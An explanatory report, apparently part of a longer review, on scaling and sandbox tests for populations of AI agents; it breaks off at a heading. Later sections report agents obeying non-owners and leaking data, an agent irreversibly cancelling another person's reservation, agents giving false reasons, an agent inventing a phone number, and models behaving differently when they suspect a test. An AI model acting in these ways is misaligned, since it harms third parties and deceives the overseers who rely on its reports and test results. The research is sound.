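In the naming game, an agent learns about the group one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and García instead studied agents that can see everyone's opinion, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). Itkin describes and retests their model in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026).

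Let *m* be the lead of one opinion over the other, measured as the difference between their shares. If 75 per cent of the group hold the first opinion and 25 per cent the second, *m* is 0.5. An agent adopts the first opinion with probability

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1].

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0, so an agent that sees an even split picks at random. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow a majority.

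If all agents choose this way, the first opinion's expected share in the next round is *P*(*m*), and its new lead is 2*P*(*m*) − 1 = tanh(*βm*). The lead stops changing when

*m* = tanh(*βm*).

An even split, *m* = 0, always satisfies this equation. The group can hold a lasting majority only if the equation has another solution. With *β* = 1.5, a starting lead of 0.5 grows to 0.64, 0.74 and 0.80, and settles at about 0.86, a split of 93 per cent to 7. With *β* = 0.8, the same lead shrinks to 0.38, 0.29 and 0.23, and eventually disappears, because *m* = 0 is the only solution.

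The dividing line is *β* = 1 because tanh(*βm*) is close to *βm* when *m* is small, so each round multiplies a small lead by about *β*. "Consensus" in this model means a lasting majority, which need not be nearly unanimous. With *β* = 1.1, the lead settles at about 0.50, a split of 75 to 25.

De Marzo and colleagues found that *β* falls as the group grows. They defined the critical group size as the size at which *β* reaches 1, beyond which a group can no longer hold a majority. It was about 50 for Llama-3-70B. For more capable models they could give only a lower bound of about 1,000, because these models still reached consensus at the largest sizes tested. The critical size also tended to be larger for models that scored higher on a general knowledge benchmark, with a correlation of about 0.75. These early results, on models from 2024 or before, seemed to set a natural limit on how many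 agents can coordinate.

Itkin argued in July 2026 that the limit comes from how agents read their prompts. The number of agents does not appear in the equation *m* = tanh(*βm*), so a group of any size can reach consensus if *β* stays above 1. A finite limit can arise only if *β* falls as the group grows. In De Marzo and colleagues' set-up, the prompt lists every other agent's opinion, so it gets longer as the group grows, and a slim majority becomes harder to spot.

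Itkin measured *β* in six models using the original prompt. All followed a 75-to-25 majority reliably at every group size, but some became worse at detecting slim majorities.

| Model | *β* as the group grew | Estimated critical size |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 | Stayed at the highest measurable level | None |
| DeepSeek-chat | Stayed at about 1.9 | None |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Fell slowly | About 1,600 |
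| Llama-3.3-70B | Fell | About 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | Fell | About 900 |

GPT-4o's *β* stopped falling when Itkin added the totals for each opinion to the prompt, which supports the idea that the long list was the problem. The totals also made the prompt a sentence longer, so Itkin ran another check that asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and *β* again stayed level. If the prompt in that check still included the full list, the result complicates the explanation, because it would mean that GPT-4o could identify a slim majority when asked and failed to use it only when forming its own opinion.

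Either way, the limit depends on what the prompt contains, and a platform that displays totals could remove it. The exact size of the limit is much less certain. Itkin's method overestimates *β* in small groups, and its estimate for Llama-3.3 is about thirty times De Marzo and colleagues' figure for the earlier Llama-3. Itkin claims only that some models have a limit and others do not.

Adding agents made agreement more certain in the naming game but could make it impossible in the majority game. Each agent in the naming game sees at most five past encounters, regardless of group size, while each agent in the majority game has more to read as the group grows. Before extrapolating from a small population, a researcher therefore needs to know whether adding agents changes what each one sees.

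### A critical mass that settles

Developers may also want to know how many agents it takes to change an established convention. Critical mass is the share of a population that must hold a behaviour before it spreads to the rest. The critical mass was about 25 per cent in a naming-game experiment with people, and estimates from theoretical models range from 10 to 40 per cent.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured this threshold in populations of language-model agents. Each run began with every ordinary agent remembering only the established word. They then added committed agents, which always used a rival word. They tried a smaller committed group if the rival word took over within 1,000 rounds and a larger one if it did not, until they had located the threshold to within one percentage point. They used four open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters,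 and again simulated large populations from stored probabilities.

In small populations, the critical mass could vary considerably from run to run. As populations grew, it rose for some pairs of words and fell for others. Above a certain size, it settled at a fixed share of the population. If that share is 21 per cent, for example, it takes 210 committed agents to change a population of 1,000 and 2,100 for a population of 10,000. Flint and colleagues reproduced the stable values by adding committed agents to the earlier mean-field equation.

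A small test can therefore make a convention look more or less secure than it will be at scale. Once the threshold stops changing with population size, a single measurement applies to every larger population of the same kind. But the size at which this happens depends on the model and the words, so researchers have to find it by testing several sizes.

The thresholds also settled at widely different values, even within one model. The words in the main experiment were names of emotions. In DeepSeek populations, a committed group of 3 per cent of agents could shift the convention from "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse took more than 63 per cent. Between "joy" and "anger" the thresholds were closer, at 21 per cent in one direction and 29 per cent in the other. A convention of "trust" gave way to "anticipation" without any committed agents, and no committed group could bring it back. For some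 pairs of words, Llama populations never settled on either one once a committed group was present. No single figure such as 25 per cent can describe how easily a population of agents changes its behaviour.

### A collapse threshold that keeps falling

In a simulated financial market, the critical share did not settle within the tested range of market sizes. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) ran markets of 100, 200, 300, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 agents for 30 simulated days, with 12 runs per condition. The agents exchanged messages over a social network and traded in a shared market. A few harmful agents ran a pump-and-dump scheme, promoting an asset to raise its price and then selling it. A run counted as a collapse if harmful messages had spread widely and, on the same day, prices were badly distorted or trading was under severe strain.

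Collapse was rare when few agents were harmful and became common over a narrow range of harmful shares. Half the runs collapsed when about 4.7 per cent of agents were harmful in a market of 100, and when about 2.2 per cent were in a market of 2,000. That is about 5 harmful agents in the small market and 44 in the large one, so the threshold is neither a fixed share nor a fixed number. Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law in which the critical share is proportional to *N*^−0.222, where *N* is the number of agents, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.152 to 0.283 for the size of the exponent. On this estimate, each doubling of the market lowers the critical share by about 14 per cent and raises the critical number by about 71 per cent.

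When the number of harmful agents in these markets stayed the same, damage fell by roughly 40 per cent each time the market doubled in size. So a developer who tests five harmful agents in larger and larger markets will see safety improve, while one who keeps the harmful share at 3 per cent will see it get worse. The better test depends on how harmful agents would enter the real market. A fixed number better represents a single attacker with a limited budget, while a fixed share better represents a fault that affects a certain percentage of agents.

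Collapses in this market seem to depend more on how messages spread from contact to contact than on how easily each agent is influenced. Doubling the average number of contacts lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents follow social information more closely had little effect. When harmful messages could reach only the direct contacts of the agents who sent them, the collapse rate never reached 50 per cent in the range tested.

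These results are better evidence about the simulated market than about language models. At most 10 of the 2,000 agents used a language model, and the rest followed programmed rules. In a comparison without language models, the critical share still fell, from 4.75 per cent with 100 agents to 3 per cent with 1,000. The size effect also depended on the type of fraud. When harmful agents traded with themselves to create false volume, no market collapsed, even when 12 per cent of agents were harmful.

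### Predicting a population from one agent

Researchers can study much larger populations if they replace each language model with a surrogate, a simple formula or table that reproduces its choices. The stored probabilities in the naming game are one example. Itkin used formulas with 2 to 12 adjustable numbers, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand answers from a model. For a simulated economy in which households decide whether to work and how much to spend, 3,000 decisions from the model cost $0.44. A laptop could then run any number of surrogate households.

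Those runs had their own finite-size effect. In real economies, wages often rise faster when unemployment is low. The correlation between unemployment and wage growth in Itkin's simulated economy was −0.34 with 20 households and −0.61 with 500. The households followed the same rule in both cases, but random variation hid more of the pattern in the smaller economy.

Itkin's main claim is that how well a simple surrogate works depends on what each agent sees. If all agents react to the same figure, such as the inflation rate, their individual differences average out. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so with 10,000 agents it is a tenth as large as with 100. If each community has its own news feed, its members all share the same distortion, which averages out as communities are added but not as existing ones gain members. If agents react only to their neighbours, the error depends on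 who is connected to whom and can increase with the number of agents.

Eight of ten predictions held when Itkin tested these ideas on the fitted responses of a DeepSeek model. The two that failed concerned the decision to work. The surrogate's error stayed at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents, although each household misread the economic signal in its own way and these errors should have cancelled out in a large population. They probably did not cancel because a household already very likely to work can hardly become more so. Reading the signal as too strong therefore changes its chance of working less than reading it as too weak does.

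Other attempts show that a surrogate for the agent leaves out conditions outside the agent that affect the results. Itkin fitted the behaviour of traders from a simulated stock market, but the copied traders did not produce the extreme price movements reported in the original study. To get them, Itkin had to strengthen the effect of trades on prices, a property of the market, not of the traders. In a copy of a well-known simulated town with 25 residents, the number who heard about a party ranged from about 7 to 19 depending on whether residents had 4 or 10 acquaintances.

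In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) examined the role of contacts in more detail. They ran networks of 1,000 agents in which each agent saw a political post and how many of its contacts had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. They used one small model, Mistral 7B, with four posts and three kinds of network. Two of these, one sparse and one denser, gave each agent a fairly similar number of contacts, while the third had a few very well-connected hubs.

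They first measured a single agent's response. For each post, they asked the model 200 times whether it would share when *m* of its *k* contacts had done so, for almost every *k* from 1 to 155. The answer depended on the number of contacts as well as the fraction *m*/*k*. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

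An agent reconsiders each time another contact shares. If its probability of sharing is *f*(*m*, *k*) at each decision, the probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)].

For example, if the probabilities at the first three decisions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, *F* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.57. Baumann and Starnini put these values into a mean-field model of the network and predicted how far each post would spread from a given number of initial sharers. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the point at which a post suddenly reached most of the network. One post, about defunding the police, spread slightly more easily than predicted.

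Predictions were much worse when the researchers averaged the response over all numbers of contacts, so that only the fraction of contacts who had shared the post mattered. On the networks with hubs, this changed the predicted final share of agents who spread the post by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. The predictions were usually too high, but for a post about gun rights on the sparse network they were too low by up to 50 points. An agent with three contacts shared that post 82 per cent of the time after one of them had, while the averaged response gave 45 per cent.

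Measuring the response in one large group did not solve the problem. When the researchers gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts, their predictions were too high or too low depending on how they applied it. Using the fraction of contacts who had shared, they predicted that every post would spread through every network from the smallest starting group. They predicted hardly any spread when they used the number of contacts instead. No standard correction would help, because the size and direction of the error depended on the post as well as the network.

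The predictions succeeded partly because of the study's design. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so a complete table of their responses describes everything they can do. Agents with memories, different instructions or access to one another's arguments would need a much larger table. Even this table took about two million queries per post, and the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

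### Testing several sizes

Researchers can combine these methods into a procedure for extrapolating to larger populations.

1. Choose an outcome and check that it depends on the agents' behaviour. In the simulated economy, households that decided at random whether to work produced a correlation between output and unemployment of −0.998, stronger than the −0.918 that the original study had reported. Matching that correlation would say nothing about the agents.
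2. Run at least four or five sizes, each two or three times the one before, with many independent runs at each. Decide in advance what grows with the population, such as contacts per agent, shared capacity or the number of harmful agents.
3. Plot the average outcome and its spread against size, with size on a logarithmic scale. A narrowing spread suggests that chance is becoming less important. A changing average means that the result still depends on size.
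4. Fit at least two models to the smaller sizes, one in which the outcome levels off and one in which it keeps changing.
5. Write down each model's prediction for a larger size, with a margin of error, before running that size. Extrapolate further only with a model that passes.

The held-back size matters because a curve can fit small populations well and still fail on larger ones. In the figures from Zhang and colleagues, for example, the critical share was 4.7 per cent with 100 agents and 4.29 per cent with 300. A power law through these two points predicts 3.7 per cent with 2,000 agents, or 73 harmful agents, but the measured value was 2.2 per cent, or 44. Someone relying on the prediction would have thought the market much safer than it was. Fitting the curve to the result for 1,000 agents as well, 2.75 per cent, lowers the prediction for 2,000 to 2.5 per cent.

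Passing one such test does not make much larger extrapolations safe. Starting from 2.2 per cent with 2,000 agents, the published power law gives a critical share of about 1.3 per cent with 20,000 agents and 0.55 per cent with a million. But the critical share might level off, as it did in the naming game. If it levelled off at 2 per cent, bringing down a market of a million agents would take 20,000 harmful ones, compared with about 5,500 under the power law. Results from 100 to 2,000 agents are not enough to tell which is right.

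A surrogate can extend the range cheaply, provided that researchers first compare it with actual language-model agents at the largest size they can afford.

The procedure assumes that the larger population uses the same models in the same proportions as the smaller one. Different models converged on different words in the naming game, and only some had a critical group size in the majority game. An update to a widely used model could therefore make the earlier measurements obsolete. Almost all these results come from populations built on a single model or on simple rules, so mixed populations need separate tests.

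It also assumes that the task stays the same. A threshold for pump-and-dump schemes did not apply to false trading volume in the same market, and a post about gun rights spread differently from posts about migration. Seemingly minor changes, such as showing totals instead of a list of opinions, can matter as much as a change of task.

The assumption about contact patterns is probably the hardest to meet, because real networks change as they grow. New members may join existing communities or form new ones, and popular agents may gain thousands of contacts. A researcher can keep the average number of contacts constant in a sandbox, but that average may change in the real network. If the real network's busiest agents have 1,000 contacts and those in the sandbox had at most 155, the researcher has not measured how the most influential agents will respond.

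## What does a sandbox miss?

Most sandboxes lack people who react as real people do, determined attackers, real losses, a realistic mix of agents, months of running time, and services that many users share. Adding more agents does not make a sandbox more realistic. Agents may also behave differently because they suspect a test. Any of these differences can change the results for a population of agents, even when the sandbox runs the same models that people will later use.

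### People, attackers and losses

When language models play the customers or colleagues around an agent, they tend to be too agreeable. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate human societies. Where researchers compared simulated conversations with real ones, the models wrote longer and more polite messages than people. In a simulation of the discussion site Reddit, an early like or dislike swayed later votes more among agents than among people. Shao also found that agent groups agree too readily.

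Simulated people also resemble each other too much. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews in which they converge towards an "average persona". Unusual customers, such as those who dispute every charge or contradict their own instructions, can cause much of the trouble. If 1 customer in 200 does this, a service with 100,000 customers has 500 of them, while a sandbox of average customers has none. However, studies disagree about whether and when agents can stand in for people, as Münker, Schwager and Rettinger note in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*.

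Sandbox builders can write attacks in advance, as Bansal and colleagues did with false credentials and hidden instructions, but a human attacker who fails will try something else. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty researchers interact with six agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to break the systems. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. In eleven case studies, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get help with forging emails.

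Real attackers might find these weaknesses more or less often than the researchers, who had permission to attack and little to gain. Still, the researchers attacked agents that ran on isolated machines with a private chat server, so a sandbox can include human attackers if its builders invite them.

A sandbox can reproduce a harmful action more easily than people's reactions to it. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's reservation and could not undo it. A sandbox could include the cancellation, but probably not the other member's complaint, the gym's response, or the man's decision whether to keep using the agent. Such reactions may limit the harm, or spread it if other members tell their agents to cancel reservations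 too.

The experiment in *Trilemma* also shows how the absence of people can affect the rates measured in a sandbox. Five agents had to assign tasks in a simulated company, and two of them knew that their employees privately refused to work with a colleague. Of 140 agents built on open models, 135 acted on that preference, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons for it. But the employees were unavailable, and the agents had instructions not to hand the decision to anyone else. Most runs ended without a valid assignment. In a real company, an agent could ask its employee what to say, and a manager would probably settle the dispute.

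### Variety, time and shared services

Many population tests use only one or two models. In each run of *Trilemma*, all five agents used the same model. Shapira and colleagues used two, but they put the four agents running Kimi K2.5 on one chat server and the two running Claude Opus on another. Agents running the same model may be especially prone to deadlock, because they are likely to have the same views about when to give way. That could have contributed to the unfinished assignments in *Trilemma*, and a test with mixed models would show whether it did.

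A short test misses behaviour that appears only after days of work. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to publish a simple iPhone app. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, but Apple took ten days to approve it. During the wait, the agent lost track of where it had stored its login details and had to ask for help. It also found a way to check on the review that cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

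A long test can also contain less independent activity than its length suggests. During the two-week test in *Agents of Chaos*, software bugs often kept scheduled tasks from starting, and people initiated most of the agents' actions.

Sandboxes usually give each test its own copy of a service, while deployed agents have to share one. Kapoor and colleagues note that Apple's app review process appears to have slowed, possibly because coding agents are producing more apps. The cause is uncertain, since the number of apps published is still well below its 2016 peak. A simulated App Store with no other applicants would not show such a delay.

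Delays can grow suddenly as a shared service approaches its capacity. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and handling times, the average time from submission to decision is

1/(*c* − *a*),

where *c* is the number of cases the service can handle per day and *a* is the number that arrive. If a service can handle 1,000 cases a day and receives 900, the average time is a hundredth of a day, or about 14 minutes. If arrivals rise by 10 per cent to 990, it is a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours. A test with one agent adds only one case and would show almost no change.

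### When separate tests are not separate

Sandboxes can also connect agents that should be isolated, which turns a test of single agents into a test of an unplanned population. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

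This kind of failure makes a test's results misleading in two ways. Agents may succeed or misbehave because of what they learned from others, so the results no longer describe an agent working alone. The results also contain less information than their number suggests. If the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* runs give about as much information about an average as

*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

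independent runs. Suppose a test has 1,200 runs and 60 per cent of them succeed. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,200 runs are worth about 10 independent ones, and the margin is roughly 30 points. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the correlation for the July test.

Developers can check for hidden influence by repeating some tasks one at a time on machines that share nothing. If the results clearly differ from those of the simultaneous runs, something other than the individual agent is affecting the results. A matching average is weaker evidence of isolation, because agents can communicate without changing the outcome developers measure.

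### Agents that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change what it does. Researchers usually measure it by having a second language model search the first model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. The result depends on what the second model is told to look for. *Propensity Inference* (2026) counts suspicion that a setting is simulated and has a separate category for uncertainty. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale from no sign of awareness to confident recognition. Neither method can detect suspicion that the model doesn't write down, and many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, or none.

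Measured rates of test awareness vary widely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of six open models to questions from MASK, a test of honesty. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no awareness of being tested, and at most 0.2 per cent clearly recognised a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, the models' reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19 per cent of hazardous tasks that required a single response. The rate was 6 per cent when the model could act, observe the result and act again. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Taraz and colleagues also often saw such suspicion in their simulated company.

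It is less clear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes where it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. The study's two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. If suspicion makes models more careful, simulations will understate how often they act unsafely in real use. But an obviously dangerous task might prompt both suspicion and caution without one causing the other. The study found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model noted that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, guessed that it was expected to pour a substance in this one, and poured it.

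An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could distort a population test more than a test of one agent, because the agent can pass it on to others. This is an inference, not a measured result. If each agent has an independent 6 per cent chance of suspecting a test, at least one will do so in 27 per cent of runs with five agents and in 95 per cent of runs with 50. Copies of one model see similar clues, so their suspicions are unlikely to be independent. Fewer runs would then include any suspicious agents, but those that did would include more of them.

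If suspicion causes the difference in behaviour in the *SayDo* figures, the distortion depends on how many agents suspect a test. When 6 per cent do, the overall rate of unsafe action is 0.06 × 24 + 0.94 × 39, or about 38 per cent, which is only 1 point below the rate without suspicion. If suspicion spreads to every agent, the rate falls to 24 per cent, which is 15 points too low. Researchers who test single agents can analyse the suspicious cases separately, but in a population, removing a suspicious agent's results does not undo the effect of its messages on the others.

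Sandbox builders can remove some of the clues that an environment is simulated. In the simulated space habitat of *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents noticed features such as placeholder names. The researchers replaced the placeholders with the names of living astronauts, used realistic dates, and made simulated time advance with each action. In the 672 episodes they later analysed, no agent claimed in its reports that the habitat was simulated. But the agents wrote these reports as part of their duties, and an agent could suspect a simulation without reporting it.

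Kapoor and colleagues instead told their agent about the test. They reasoned that tests are increasingly difficult to hide from capable models, and that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knows about the test. Awareness is a bigger problem when researchers are studying how an agent chooses to behave. Even in this test, telling the agent may have affected its behavior. It knew that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and it invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one.

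Agents can also mistake the real world for a test. Taraz and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report on an incident in which agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation. The agents explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people on the real internet. An agent that takes more risks when it thinks nothing is real could therefore be more dangerous once deployed than a test of its caution suggests.

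### Checking a sandbox against the world

To test external validity, researchers compare a sandbox with evidence from outside it. The studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed often did this poorly. In 22 of the 35, the main check was subjective, such as whether the behaviour looked believable, and 15 used only subjective checks. Some researchers asked a language model to judge the realism. According to an earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, most of the studies relied on a single run.

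The review covers simulations of people and leaves out systems built mainly to complete tasks, so its figures don't apply directly to agent sandboxes. Agent sandboxes have the advantage of using the actual models that companies plan to deploy, but their builders still have to check the simulated customers, the services and the mix of situations.

One way to check a sandbox is to test whether it reproduces known field data. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) gives the example of AgentSociety, whose developers compared its results with social surveys. For an agent market, researchers could compare prices, returns and the time customers take to buy with records from a real market.

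A simulation that closely matches real behaviour can still be misleading. Language models are trained on much of the research on human behaviour, so they may reproduce a famous finding from memory. Researchers may also match something irrelevant to their question. Larooij and Törnberg found social media simulations that imitated the style of posts, although their purpose was to learn how platform changes affect users. For that purpose, it matters more whether simulated users share posts and respond to each other as real users do. Pattern-oriented modelling offers some protection by requiring a simulation to match several patterns, such as individual purchases and the spread of prices across a market. A wrong model can match one pattern by luck or because it was tuned to, but it is less likely to match several.

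A stricter method is to predict data that researchers have held back. In one study in the review, researchers gave simulated shoppers part of real customers' Amazon purchase histories, then checked whether the agents made the purchases in the remaining part. To test a population, researchers could fit a sandbox to a market before a fee change and use it to predict what happened afterwards. This test resembles the decision the sandbox is supposed to inform. If the change happened after the model's training ended, its training data can't include the result.

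Researchers should also vary their assumptions, including the wording of prompts, the version of the model and the behaviour of simulated customers, but testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simple simulation with 100 agents that would cost about $5 per run at OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025. Eight uncertain assumptions with three plausible values each give 6,561 combinations, and running each one ten times would cost about $328,000. Changing one assumption at a time would need only 17 settings and cost about $850, but it can miss effects that appear only when two assumptions change together. Agents that use tools and long memories cost far more per run, so researchers often have to choose which assumptions to test.

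A sandbox result that changes with a minor detail, such as the layout of a prompt, is too fragile to guide a decision. A result that stays the same could still be wrong, because every version of the sandbox may share the same mistake. Varying the assumptions can therefore supplement field data but cannot replace it.

### When an inaccurate sandbox is still useful

An inaccurate sandbox can still rank two designs correctly, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. Very simple models have also long helped researchers understand complicated systems. Larooij and Törnberg cite Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simple preferences about neighbours can divide a whole population. The model doesn't describe any city accurately, but it shows a process that could occur in many places. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that simulations with language models are as useful in this way,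 because Schelling's model is useful for its simplicity, while language models are complex and hard to interpret.

A developer who only needs to choose between two designs may not need a full explanation. Let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be the designs' true results, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the sandbox's errors for each. The difference measured in the sandbox is

(*T*₁ − *T*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂).

A sandbox can make large errors in estimating the results of two designs and still rank them correctly, as long as the two errors differ by less than the true results do.

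Suppose one marketplace lets customers cancel a bad purchase by complaining, while another withholds payment until the goods arrive. In real use, 80 per cent of customers are satisfied with the complaint system and 74 per cent with delayed payment. A sandbox that overstates both figures by 10 points still ranks the designs correctly, at 90 and 84 per cent. But if the simulated customers are too polite to complain, the complaint system's figure might fall from 90 to 78 per cent, and the developer would choose delayed payment, the worse design.

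A sandbox's errors are likely to be similar for two ways of ordering search results if the customers and sellers are the same in both. The errors are less likely to be similar when only one of the two designs depends on reputation, punishment or visible monitoring, because reputation matters less when nobody can lose real business, and monitoring may make agents suspect a test. A large difference between designs that persists under many plausible assumptions deserves more trust than a small one from a single set-up.

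This defence is not yet well established for populations of AI agents. Researchers could test it by running several pairs of designs both in a sandbox and in the field and counting how often the same design wins in both. If the sandbox results were no better than coin tosses, the chance of their matching the field results in all of eight independent pairs would be 1 in 256. Eight matches out of eight would therefore support using the sandbox for similar choices, though not for every design.

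### Taking the test into the real world

Kapoor and colleagues recommend evaluating agents on long real-world tasks, which they call open-world evaluations. These usually involve live services or users. Researchers run only a few and study the agents' records closely instead of relying on one score. They may help an agent past an obstacle unrelated to the ability they want to measure, as long as they document each intervention.

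The app experiment shows what this can add. The agent needed help five times, but four of those cases came from Apple's rules or a software crash, and only the lost login details counted against the agent. The records also revealed the invented phone number, which a pass-or-fail result would have hidden. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so publication alone was weak evidence of quality.

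Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they are measuring, do trial runs first, watch the agent during the test, and publish its records and costs. These practices make the evidence easier to check, but the test is still hard to repeat because websites change and a later agent may find an account of the earlier test online. With only a few runs, chance can also affect the results more than the difference between two agents does. An open-world evaluation is therefore better at showing that an agent can do something than at showing how reliably it does it or which agent is best.

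A test with one agent also doesn't show what happens when many agents do the same thing. One app adds almost nothing to Apple's review queue, but the agent's work before review cost only $25, and much of the set-up could be reused for more apps. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because others could use the same approach to submit large numbers of apps.

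## What do small trials with real people and real goods add?

Small live trials add people with their own preferences, instead of ones scripted by researchers, and deals with real consequences. They can also include enough agents to form a population, unlike a test in which one agent publishes an app. The most carefully measured example is a market that Anthropic ran among its own staff in December 2025. Two longer trials, one in a laboratory and one on the open internet, were less tightly controlled but gave agents more ways to affect one another.

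### One office market, run four times

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods among 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent. Each employee had a $100 budget, which the company paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold.

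The agents traded on Slack, a workplace chat service. The software gave them turns in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal, and they haggled in ordinary language. Participants could not step in or approve a purchase. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement for real use.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods in each. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only run A was real, and participants learned this only after a survey about the results of all four. Run A's agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items, and the participants then met to exchange the goods.

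Opus agents did better than Haiku agents on most objective measures. The intervals below follow from Anthropic's published p-values, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.8 to 3.3 more |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.2 lower to 13.5 higher |
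| Price received as seller | $2.68 more | $0.26 to $5.10 more |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less | $0.48 to $4.42 less |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.27 lower to 0.70 higher |

A difference of two deals is large, because the average participant in run A took part in only 5.4. The price effects are also large compared with the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer bought the same broken folding bike for $38 from a Haiku seller and for $65 from an Opus seller.

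Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the table's estimate of the effect of the buyer's model, perhaps because the two groups of deals involved different goods. The table's estimates avoid that problem by comparing the same items across runs. But they cover only completed deals, and Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect on price if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

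### What parallel markets can establish

In a single market of 69 people, the Opus users might happen to own better things than the Haiku users. Anthropic's estimate for the number of deals avoids this by comparing each person with themselves:

*yᵢᵣ* = *aᵢ* + *bOᵢᵣ* + *eᵢᵣ*.

Here *yᵢᵣ* is the number of deals that person *i* made in run *r*, and *aᵢ* stands for everything about them that stays the same between runs, such as their goods and instructions. *Oᵢᵣ* is 1 if the person had Opus and 0 if they had Haiku, *b* is the effect of Opus, and *eᵢᵣ* is chance variation. Only people whose model changed between the two mixed runs contribute to the estimate of *b*. If one of them made 7 deals with Opus and 5 with Haiku, and another made 4 with Opus and 3 with Haiku, the estimate from those two is 1.5.

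Running copies of the market without honouring the deals also let researchers test a worse agent without harming anyone. Run A, whose deals were honoured, used only Opus, so nobody sold a real bike for too little because of Haiku. The other runs had to go unhonoured if they were to use the same goods, because a snowboard can actually be handed over in only one run.

The design is less informative about what would happen if everyone had the stronger model. The buyer pays the seller's extra $2.68, so if both sides changed from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects would nearly cancel, leaving a rise of about 23 cents. Some of the extra deals may also be ones that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made. Run A, where every agent used Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged about 199.

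Researchers can measure the effect on everyone by comparing whole markets, but Anthropic had only two of each type. Even if both all-Opus markets had done better than both mixed ones, that ranking would occur by chance one time in six. With four markets of each type, the chance of all four all-Opus markets ranking above all four mixed ones would be 1 in 70. Running the extra markets would take more computing but no more goods or interviews.

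Running more copies of the market would not correct for the features they all share. The participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues, and one told his agent that it mattered to seem nice. All the agents came from one model family. The market lasted a week, and Anthropic did not try to make it competitive or adversarial. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, doubts that better haggling would earn online sellers much today, when most of them charge fixed prices. The office market is more informative about a dense cluster, a group in which nearly everyone has an agent, because agents represented both sides in every deal.

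### Did people notice a weaker agent?

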